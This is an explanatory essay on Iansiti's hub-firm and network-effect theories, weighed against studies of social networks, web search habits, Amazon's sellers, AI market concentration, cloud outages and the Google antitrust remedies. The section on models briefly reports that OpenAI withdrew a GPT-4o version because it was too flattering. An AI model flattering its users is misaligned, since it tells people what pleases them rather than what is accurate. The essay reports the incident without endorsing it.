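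Iansiti does seem to have changed his mind about the domino effect. In 2017 he argued that a hub's data and users would help it dominate the next industry. In a 2021 discussion of advertising, he wrote that data from one product are generally specific to that product and may add little to data from another. He still gave examples of reuse, such as Google using location data for both search results and advertising, but he no longer treated an advantage in one market as something a hub could readily carry into another.

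### Clients and testimony

The 2017 article includes the disclosure "Both of us work or have worked with some of the firms mentioned." Iansiti's author biography for his 2020 book with Lakhani describes him as an adviser to Global 1000 companies and lists Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Google among the organisations he has researched.

The data paper's disclosure in CPI Antitrust Chronicle is more specific. According to a footnote, Iansiti and Keystone had consulted for Facebook and most other technology platforms, and for the US Department of Justice and the European Commission. The footnote lists no sponsor for the paper. It acknowledges four people for help with the analysis, including Rohit Chatterjee, a Keystone partner.

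In *New Research Establishes First Data Value Framework*, Chatterjee later presented the paper as useful to litigators and regulators and offered the services of Keystone's experts, including Iansiti, to people who needed data valued. The framework is therefore both research and part of what Keystone sells.

Iansiti has testified for the government as well as for Microsoft. In 2004 the Justice Department called him as an expert when it tried to stop the software company Oracle from buying its rival PeopleSoft. Oracle asked the court to exclude him. The department opposed the request in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Defendant's Motion* (2004), and the judge let him testify, according to eWeek's *Judge Rules Expert Witnesses Will Take the Stand*. The government lost the case.

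Iansiti had consulted for Facebook before he argued that its network effects are weaker than people think, so measurements by other researchers deserve more weight on that question. His record doesn't suggest that he argues only for large companies.

### What connections are worth

In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) asked 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform for a month. In the second of two survey waves, the researchers picked 1% of participants at random and offered them real payments based on their choices, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

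The average answer ranged from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. The researchers compared each person's answer with their number of connections and attributed 20 to 34 percent of each platform's value to direct connections. The rest came from everything else the platforms offer, such as news feeds, job searches, marketplaces and short videos.

On Facebook, having twice as many friends was associated with an extra $5.04 a month in value. By that rough measure, a new network with 160 of a user's 320 Facebook friends would be worth about $5 a month less to that user than Facebook, which better features might make up for. A network with only five of those friends would be worth about $30 a month less, because going from 320 to five means halving the number six times. So a rival doesn't need everyone, but it does need a good part of each user's own circle. Facebook overcame MySpace's early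 lead in much this way, by recruiting college friends together.

Going from 100 friends to 200 adds as much value as going from 200 to 400, so each extra friend is worth less than the one before. This pattern is much closer to the cautious n log n formula in the notes to the 2020 book than to Metcalfe's law, and it supports Iansiti's later position over his 2017 one.

The dollar figures are somewhat uncertain because friends were not assigned at random. People who like Facebook probably add more friends, which would make connections look more valuable than they are. But the estimate also leaves out the value that strangers provide by listing items in a marketplace or making short videos, so total network effects could be larger than 34 percent.

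Aral and colleagues also found that people valued a connection more if they were also connected to that person on another platform. They conclude that social networks are complements rather than substitutes. If so, multihoming is weaker evidence of competition than Iansiti assumes, because someone who joins a second network may not use the first any less. Part of the pattern may reflect closeness, though, since close friends tend to connect on several platforms.

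*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It compared how people valued other apps when they alone gave up TikTok with how they valued them when a ban took TikTok away from everyone. Other social apps looked like closer substitutes when friends moved too. This difference was larger among people who expected their friends to spend much more time on the other app.

This finding supports Iansiti's argument about the size of the market, because it suggests that TikTok and its rivals compete. In November 2025 a federal judge reached a similar view, ruling that the government hadn't proved Facebook's parent, Meta, was a monopolist, partly because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. But the same finding also shows how a network can keep users who would be happy to leave together, because each of them, deciding alone, would be moving to a platform without their friends.

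### Habit and data in web search

People can change search engines in a few clicks, without their friends having to switch too, so if Google's position depends on something other than quality, the most likely explanations are data and habit. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested both with 2,354 American desktop users, recording their searches through a browser extension. Before the experiment, 96 percent of participants did most of their searching on Google.

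The researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing. They offered most of another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent of the Google users accepted. When the payment ended and they had to choose again, 33 percent of those who had switched kept Bing, or about 19 percent of everyone who received the offer, compared with 1.2 percent in the first group. Many said Bing was better than they had expected.

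A third group was paid $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, with no further instructions. Among those who accepted, Bing still had 46 percent of searches after two months. Of those who kept Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

The researchers used these results to model the American desktop search market. In the model, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent if everyone paid attention, could switch freely and knew how good both search engines were. Google would keep about three-quarters of the market, so most of its lead reflects what people prefer, but a substantial part comes from users who have never properly tried Bing.

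Data seemed to matter much less. Using Bing's internal records, Allcott and colleagues estimated how search results improve as the company collects more queries and clicks. They calculated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. In their model, sharing data would barely change market shares. In September 2025 the judge in the government's case against Google ordered the company to share some search data with competitors, and their results suggest the order will do little for Bing.

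The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is the most speculative part of the study. It concerns a company that already has billions of searches to learn from, and a newcomer in the first stage of the learning curve might gain far more. It also leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more users. The participants were better educated and richer than average, and none of the tests covered phones. Microsoft supplied the data, three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

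The experiment's result on habit is awkward for Iansiti's theory. His checklist doesn't include inattention or never having tried a rival, yet in this market both seem to protect the leader more than extra data do. The experiment also shows why being able to multihome matters little unless people do it. Bing was free and a few clicks away, but almost nobody used it until someone paid them to. Google reportedly spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and phones, which makes sense if defaults keep people from discovering the alternatives.

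### When learning protects a firm

Andrei Hagiu and his coauthor Julian Wright have a general explanation for why data are often a weak defence against rivals. In a passage quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu says that learning loops "are not as powerful or as enduring" as network effects. People who join a social network want particular people to be there, and a rival can't supply them. But customers of a product that learns from data only want it to work well, so a rival can satisfy them by buying similar data, copying the improvement or finding another way to make its own product good enough.

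Hagiu and Wright (2020) set out the exceptions in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*. Data protect a firm best when they add much to the product's basic value, when the gains level off slowly, and when the data stay relevant for years. Rivals must also find it hard to obtain the data or copy the improvements. Data from a smart thermostat give a firm little protection because the device can learn a household's habits in a few days. Data from driver-assistance systems protect a firm better because rare situations keep turning up and small gains in accuracy are worth paying for.

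A learning effect works like a network effect only if one customer's data improves the product for other customers, and soon enough for current customers to benefit. A service that learns only about each person separately gives that person a reason to stay, but doesn't give newcomers a reason to prefer the larger firm.

Iansiti draws on this distinction in his data paper but reaches a different conclusion about cars. He argues that because rare situations never run out, Waymo's extra data become less and less useful relative to their cost, especially when lessons from one city don't carry over to the next. By Hagiu and Wright's reasoning, the same rare situations should protect the leader, because a rival must also learn to handle them before its cars are safe to ride in. The closures of Argo and of Cruise's robotaxi service fit Hagiu and Wright's view better, although driverless cars are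 so expensive to develop that lack of money alone may explain both failures.

### Amazon and its sellers

A hub can also profit from controlling access, even where its data advantage is small. In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu, who wrote the platform papers with Iansiti, and the economist Qihong Liu followed more than 150,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon in 22 subcategories. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling about 3 percent of them itself.

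Amazon was more likely to start selling a seller's product itself when the product was popular and had good reviews. The affected sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon, while customers paid less for shipping. At a constant rate, Amazon would enter about 17 percent of the products in five years, and these would probably make up a larger share of sales because it favoured popular products. This pattern would be expected in a competitive bottleneck, where sellers keep joining even though success makes the hub more likely to compete with them.

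The study doesn't establish that Amazon used private data to choose its targets, since anyone visiting the site can see reviews and sales rankings. A conventional department store can also copy its suppliers' best products, but it usually doesn't have so many small suppliers with no comparable place to sell.

Amazon was also entering product lines inside its own store, where it already had the customers. The domino effect is a much larger claim, and none of these studies measured it. A proper test would compare hubs' entries into new industries with entries by equally rich companies that weren't hubs. If the hubs did no better, their success in those industries would owe more to money than to their networks or data.

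## Concentration, fragility and control in today's AI markets

Public statements by Iansiti about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to find. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote a Harvard Business Review article about spreading digital tools through a company's workforce rather than about who controls AI models.

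In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) drew on a survey of business leaders to judge whether generative AI markets would stay competitive. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, which Lakhani has chaired, concluded from their work that the market "may stay contestable longer than Web 2.0 did". Web 2.0 was the era of social media and other online platforms.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the strongest families of language models, were not on the 2017 list of hubs. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that Google looked like the obvious winner that year. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had plenty of money and computers. The two start-ups overtook it anyway, which counts against the domino effect. But both rent computing from hubs and have taken hubs' money. Microsoft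 had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by late 2023, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. So concentration may differ across chips, cloud computing, models and the channels through which people reach them.

### Chips and cloud computing

In 2023, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, according to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Iansiti and Lakhani's checklist explains part of this share. Programmers write for Nvidia's software, CUDA, which gives Nvidia's buyers more ready-made tools and attracts more programmers. But large customers multihome, as Anthropic does by using chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The checklist therefore gives mixed results for a market that was close to a monopoly. It leaves out the money and years needed to develop a new chip, which the OECD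 counts among the main barriers to entry.

The checklist is more accurate for cloud computing, where companies rent computers over the internet. Customers gain little from each other's presence and can use several clouds, so no single provider should take the whole market. None has, but three companies held 74 percent of it in 2023. They owe much of that share to spending that few others can match. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports plans totaling as much as $740 billion for just four of them.

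### Models

The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453, and prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent. Counts of developers and models make the market look more open than it is, because a developer with a hundred customers counts as much as OpenAI. A better sign of competition is that the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price has risen from two to eight in three years, and models keep that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because entry is expensive.

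The checklist doesn't predict tipping here either. Someone who asks a chatbot for help gains almost nothing directly from its other users. Goldstein and Salib argue that learning effects are weak too. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Good practice problems matter more than records of users' conversations. Training on what users like can even do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too flattering. Goldstein and Salib also cite Iansiti's 2021 paper on social networks for the point that network effects alone don't produce a monopoly.

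Their other main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. In the scaling law they cite, prediction error falls as computing increases, with an exponent of about −0.05, which is even slower than the fall with more text in Baidu's chart. A company with a tenth of the leader's computing therefore has an error only about 12 percent higher. Better methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million, though that figure leaves out its research costs.

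How much this protects competition depends on how fast the leaders are improving, since a six-month lag is a bigger gap in capability when progress is faster. The evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The checklist doesn't describe this learning effect, which relies on the developer's own models and computers, so a rival can't weaken it by winning customers and their data.

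Language models also fit the collision theory imperfectly, because the cost of serving one more customer isn't negligible. Goldstein and Salib put the cost of answering ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, several times what they think OpenAI spent on training GPT-5. That is under $6 for each of its 900 million users, but the cost grows with use. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, process far more text per task than chatbots, so the OECD warns that the cost of using AI could rise even as the price per word falls.

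### Distribution and the case for concern

The checklist's clearest warning is about distribution, meaning the phones, browsers and office programs through which people reach a model. Most people carry one phone, and the company behind it decides what comes installed. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85 percent of the US chatbot market in December 2024 and that Google's Gemini had 7 percent, according to the findings in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). By October 2026 the Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Google can promote Gemini through Android, Chrome and search, so Gemini's growth is perhaps the best evidence for the domino effect in AI, though improvements in the product could also explain it.

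Apple can favour one AI model over another without having a leading model of its own. It built ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024, then announced with Google in January 2026 that Gemini would power a new version of Siri.

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, and acknowledge that this excludes arguments about companies that own several layers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes those arguments in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). He says today's largest technology companies grew up on an open internet, closed their own systems once dominant, and are now doing the same with AI. A company that controls computing can give its own models better access or bundle them with its other services, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. Developers who build on a closed model also depend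 on its owner's decisions. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

Wheeler also cites research showing that closed models, which customers can use but not copy, have about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. This implies that customers pay about six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones. Few would do that if open models were full substitutes, so cheap followers evidently constrain the leaders less than Goldstein and Salib suggest. Wheeler blames lock-in, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the data came from OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch models. Customers may think the best models are worth the price, or they may not have tried the alternatives, like the Google users who had never given Bing a chance.

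OpenAI has become less dependent on any one hub. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. Within a week OpenAI also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In line with the checklist, using several clouds gives OpenAI bargaining power, but Microsoft and Amazon were both on the 2017 list of hubs. Competition among model makers may enrich the hubs, because each model maker has to rent more computing to keep up.

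### Concentration among the firms that use AI

Concentration among the firms that use AI is separate from concentration among its suppliers, since a dominant supplier could still sell to large and small firms alike. The collision theory suggests that firms run on AI should gain a growing lead over other firms. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) predict that large firms' lead grows only at first.

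In their model, a firm must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, which is easier for a large firm to justify. When AI gets cheaper, the firms that already have it use more of it and grow, which raises concentration. Smaller firms also begin to adopt it, which lowers concentration. The second effect becomes stronger than the first when about 15 percent of firms use AI. US adoption is about 18 percent, so the economists expect concentration to fall.

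Their data support the first half of this story better than the second. They measured AI adoption by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in adoption was associated with an additional increase of about 8 percentage points in the top firm's share of an industry's sales. From 2019 to 2025, the additional increase was 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the link to rising concentration disappeared but did not reverse. The paper is also an incomplete draft, and 18 percent is close enough to 15 that a modest error in the model could change the forecast.

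Markups, the gap between prices and costs, rose with AI adoption in both periods. Firms may therefore be gaining power over prices even in industries where the leader's share isn't growing. The model assumes many competing AI suppliers, so it doesn't cover the case where one hub controls the supply.

### What happens when a hub fails

Iansiti and Lakhani warn in chapter 8 of their book that removing hub firms, or even problems at those firms, can lead to "potentially catastrophic events". Worries of this kind draw on a result that Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási published in 2000. They removed nodes from two kinds of network, one with hubs and one in which every node had a similar number of links, to see when each would break apart.

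Random failures usually miss the hubs because there are so few of them. If a network has 1,000 nodes and ten are hubs, removing ten nodes at random leaves every hub in place about nine times out of ten. Agranat and Gal (2026), in *Hub Power and Hub(uses)*, a legal analysis that uses network science, report that a network without hubs typically breaks up after losing about 60 percent of its nodes at random, while one with hubs typically holds together until almost all are gone. But removing just 5 to 15 percent of the hubs can break it up, although losing a single hub rarely does.

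Amazon's cloud failure of 20 October 2025 allows a rough test. In *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, Amazon traces the failure to two copies of a program that maintains the internet address of a database service. One copy, running late, wrote an old set of addresses over the current one. The other copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the address blank, so other programs couldn't find the database. Engineers had to repair the address by hand.

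The database came back in just under three hours. By then Amazon's system for starting new servers, which relied on the database, had a backlog it couldn't clear, and some services had trouble for more than 14 hours. The failure disrupted Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the AI search company Perplexity, among many others.

This fits the network result fairly well, since losing one hub did widespread damage but left the internet connected. Amazon isn't really a single node, though. Its other regions kept running, and customers who had copied their data to one of them could still use it there. But the regions shared software, and Amazon afterwards switched off the faulty program worldwide until it could fix it. Removing nodes at random doesn't account for the possibility that a flaw in shared software could take down many hubs at once without any attack.

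Technical fragility is also different from economic dependence. A company that keeps a second copy of its data in another Amazon region is safer from outages but just as exposed to Amazon's prices. And a company can cause a large outage without being a hub in Iansiti and Lakhani's sense, as the security firm CrowdStrike did in July 2024 when its faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

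Economic dependence means that a customer can lose a service even when it works perfectly. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI programming tools, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its models that Windsurf had been buying. It gave less than a week's notice. Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A second model supplier would have helped in both cases, but a spare data centre would not.

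### Keystones and fiduciaries

Iansiti's main answer to the power of hubs predates his work with Lakhani. In *The Keystone Advantage* (2004), he and Roy Levien compared groups of interdependent companies to ecosystems. A keystone species is one that many others depend on, such as the sea otters that protect kelp forests by eating the urchins that feed on kelp. A keystone firm gives its partners tools they can build on and leaves them enough of the profit to stay healthy. Iansiti and Levien contrasted it with firms that take over their partners' work or keep most of the value. They saw keystone strategy as serving the hub's own interests, because a hub whose partners are failing has less to offer its customers.

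That reasoning depends on the hub needing its partners, so it weakens once the hub can do their work itself. Amazon, for example, could replace some of its sellers, and Anthropic competes with companies that build on its models by selling its own programming tool, Claude Code.

Iansiti and Lakhani borrow the idea of "information fiduciaries" from the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain to protect people whose data is held by hub firms. Doctors and lawyers learn private things about their clients and have a legal duty not to use that information against the clients' interests. Balkin and Zittrain would give companies that hold personal data a similar duty. Such a duty seems well suited to chatbots, since people tell them about their illnesses and debts.

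The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that depends on targeted advertising can't easily be loyal to its users when its directors also owe loyalty to shareholders. A law could put users first, but the duty would still only protect individuals from betrayal. It wouldn't protect app developers or sellers from high fees, or make any hub smaller.

### Whether a piece would win again

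Iansiti and Lakhani write that breaking up a winner-take-all firm "makes little sense", because one of the pieces would win again. This is plausible for some break-ups. If a court split a social network into two identical ones with half the users each, people would have good reason to gather on one of them. But in the recent US cases, the government has sought to separate a company's different businesses.

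In the search case, the government wanted Google to sell its browser, Chrome, whose default setting accounts for about 20 percent of US searches. The government's economist estimated that a sale would shift about 7 percent of the market to rivals. The sale would not have split Google into two search companies that competed until one won.

In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome, though his reasons differed from Iansiti and Lakhani's. He found too little proof that Google owed its dominance to its illegal contracts rather than to a better product. He also noted that more than 80 percent of Chrome's users live outside the United States and that Chrome would be hard to run without Google's systems.

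Mehta drew almost the opposite lesson from network effects. They had strengthened Google's lead, so he thought ending its exclusive contracts would not be enough to restore competition. He therefore also ordered Google to share data and to supply competitors with search results while they build their own technology. He extended the ban on exclusive deals to the Gemini app. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described the remedies proceedings as partly about preventing what is essentially the domino effect, in which Google's dominance in search would carry over into generative AI.

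A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined in September 2026 to make Google sell parts of its advertising business, although she had found that it coerced publishers into using one product to get access to another. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. His institute had filed briefs supporting the government. US agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. These cases therefore have not tested the claim that one piece of a broken-up company would come to dominate the market again.

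Both sides in the Google search case have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others.

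Agranat and Gal's work gives a reason to doubt that one piece of a broken-up platform would always win. They use "hub" for the best-connected participants on a platform, such as star musicians or large publishers, not for the firm that owns it. Other users follow these hubs, so a platform's strength depends partly on where the hubs go. Agranat and Gal suggest that in extreme cases a court could transfer some hubs to a rival platform, which they consider less drastic than a break-up. By the same logic, if the most popular sellers or musicians appeared on both halves of a divided platform, customers would have less reason to gather on one.

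Their idea is untested, and platforms can survive losing a very prominent participant, as Facebook and Twitter did after banning Donald Trump in 2021. It is also of little use for language models, because their users mostly have no links to one another.

Relying on keystone strategy leaves the hub to judge its own conduct. Iansiti and Lakhani accept this objection and reply that regulators and communities must act as checks. But regulators are slow. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, won in August 2024 and was still arguing about the remedy in late 2026. In the meantime, ChatGPT appeared and gained hundreds of millions of users.

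Communities of open-source developers have acted faster. The OECD credits open models with lowering the cost of entry and putting pressure on established firms' prices. But the most capable open models come mainly from companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that can stop releasing them at any time. Alibaba was also one of the hubs on the 2017 list.
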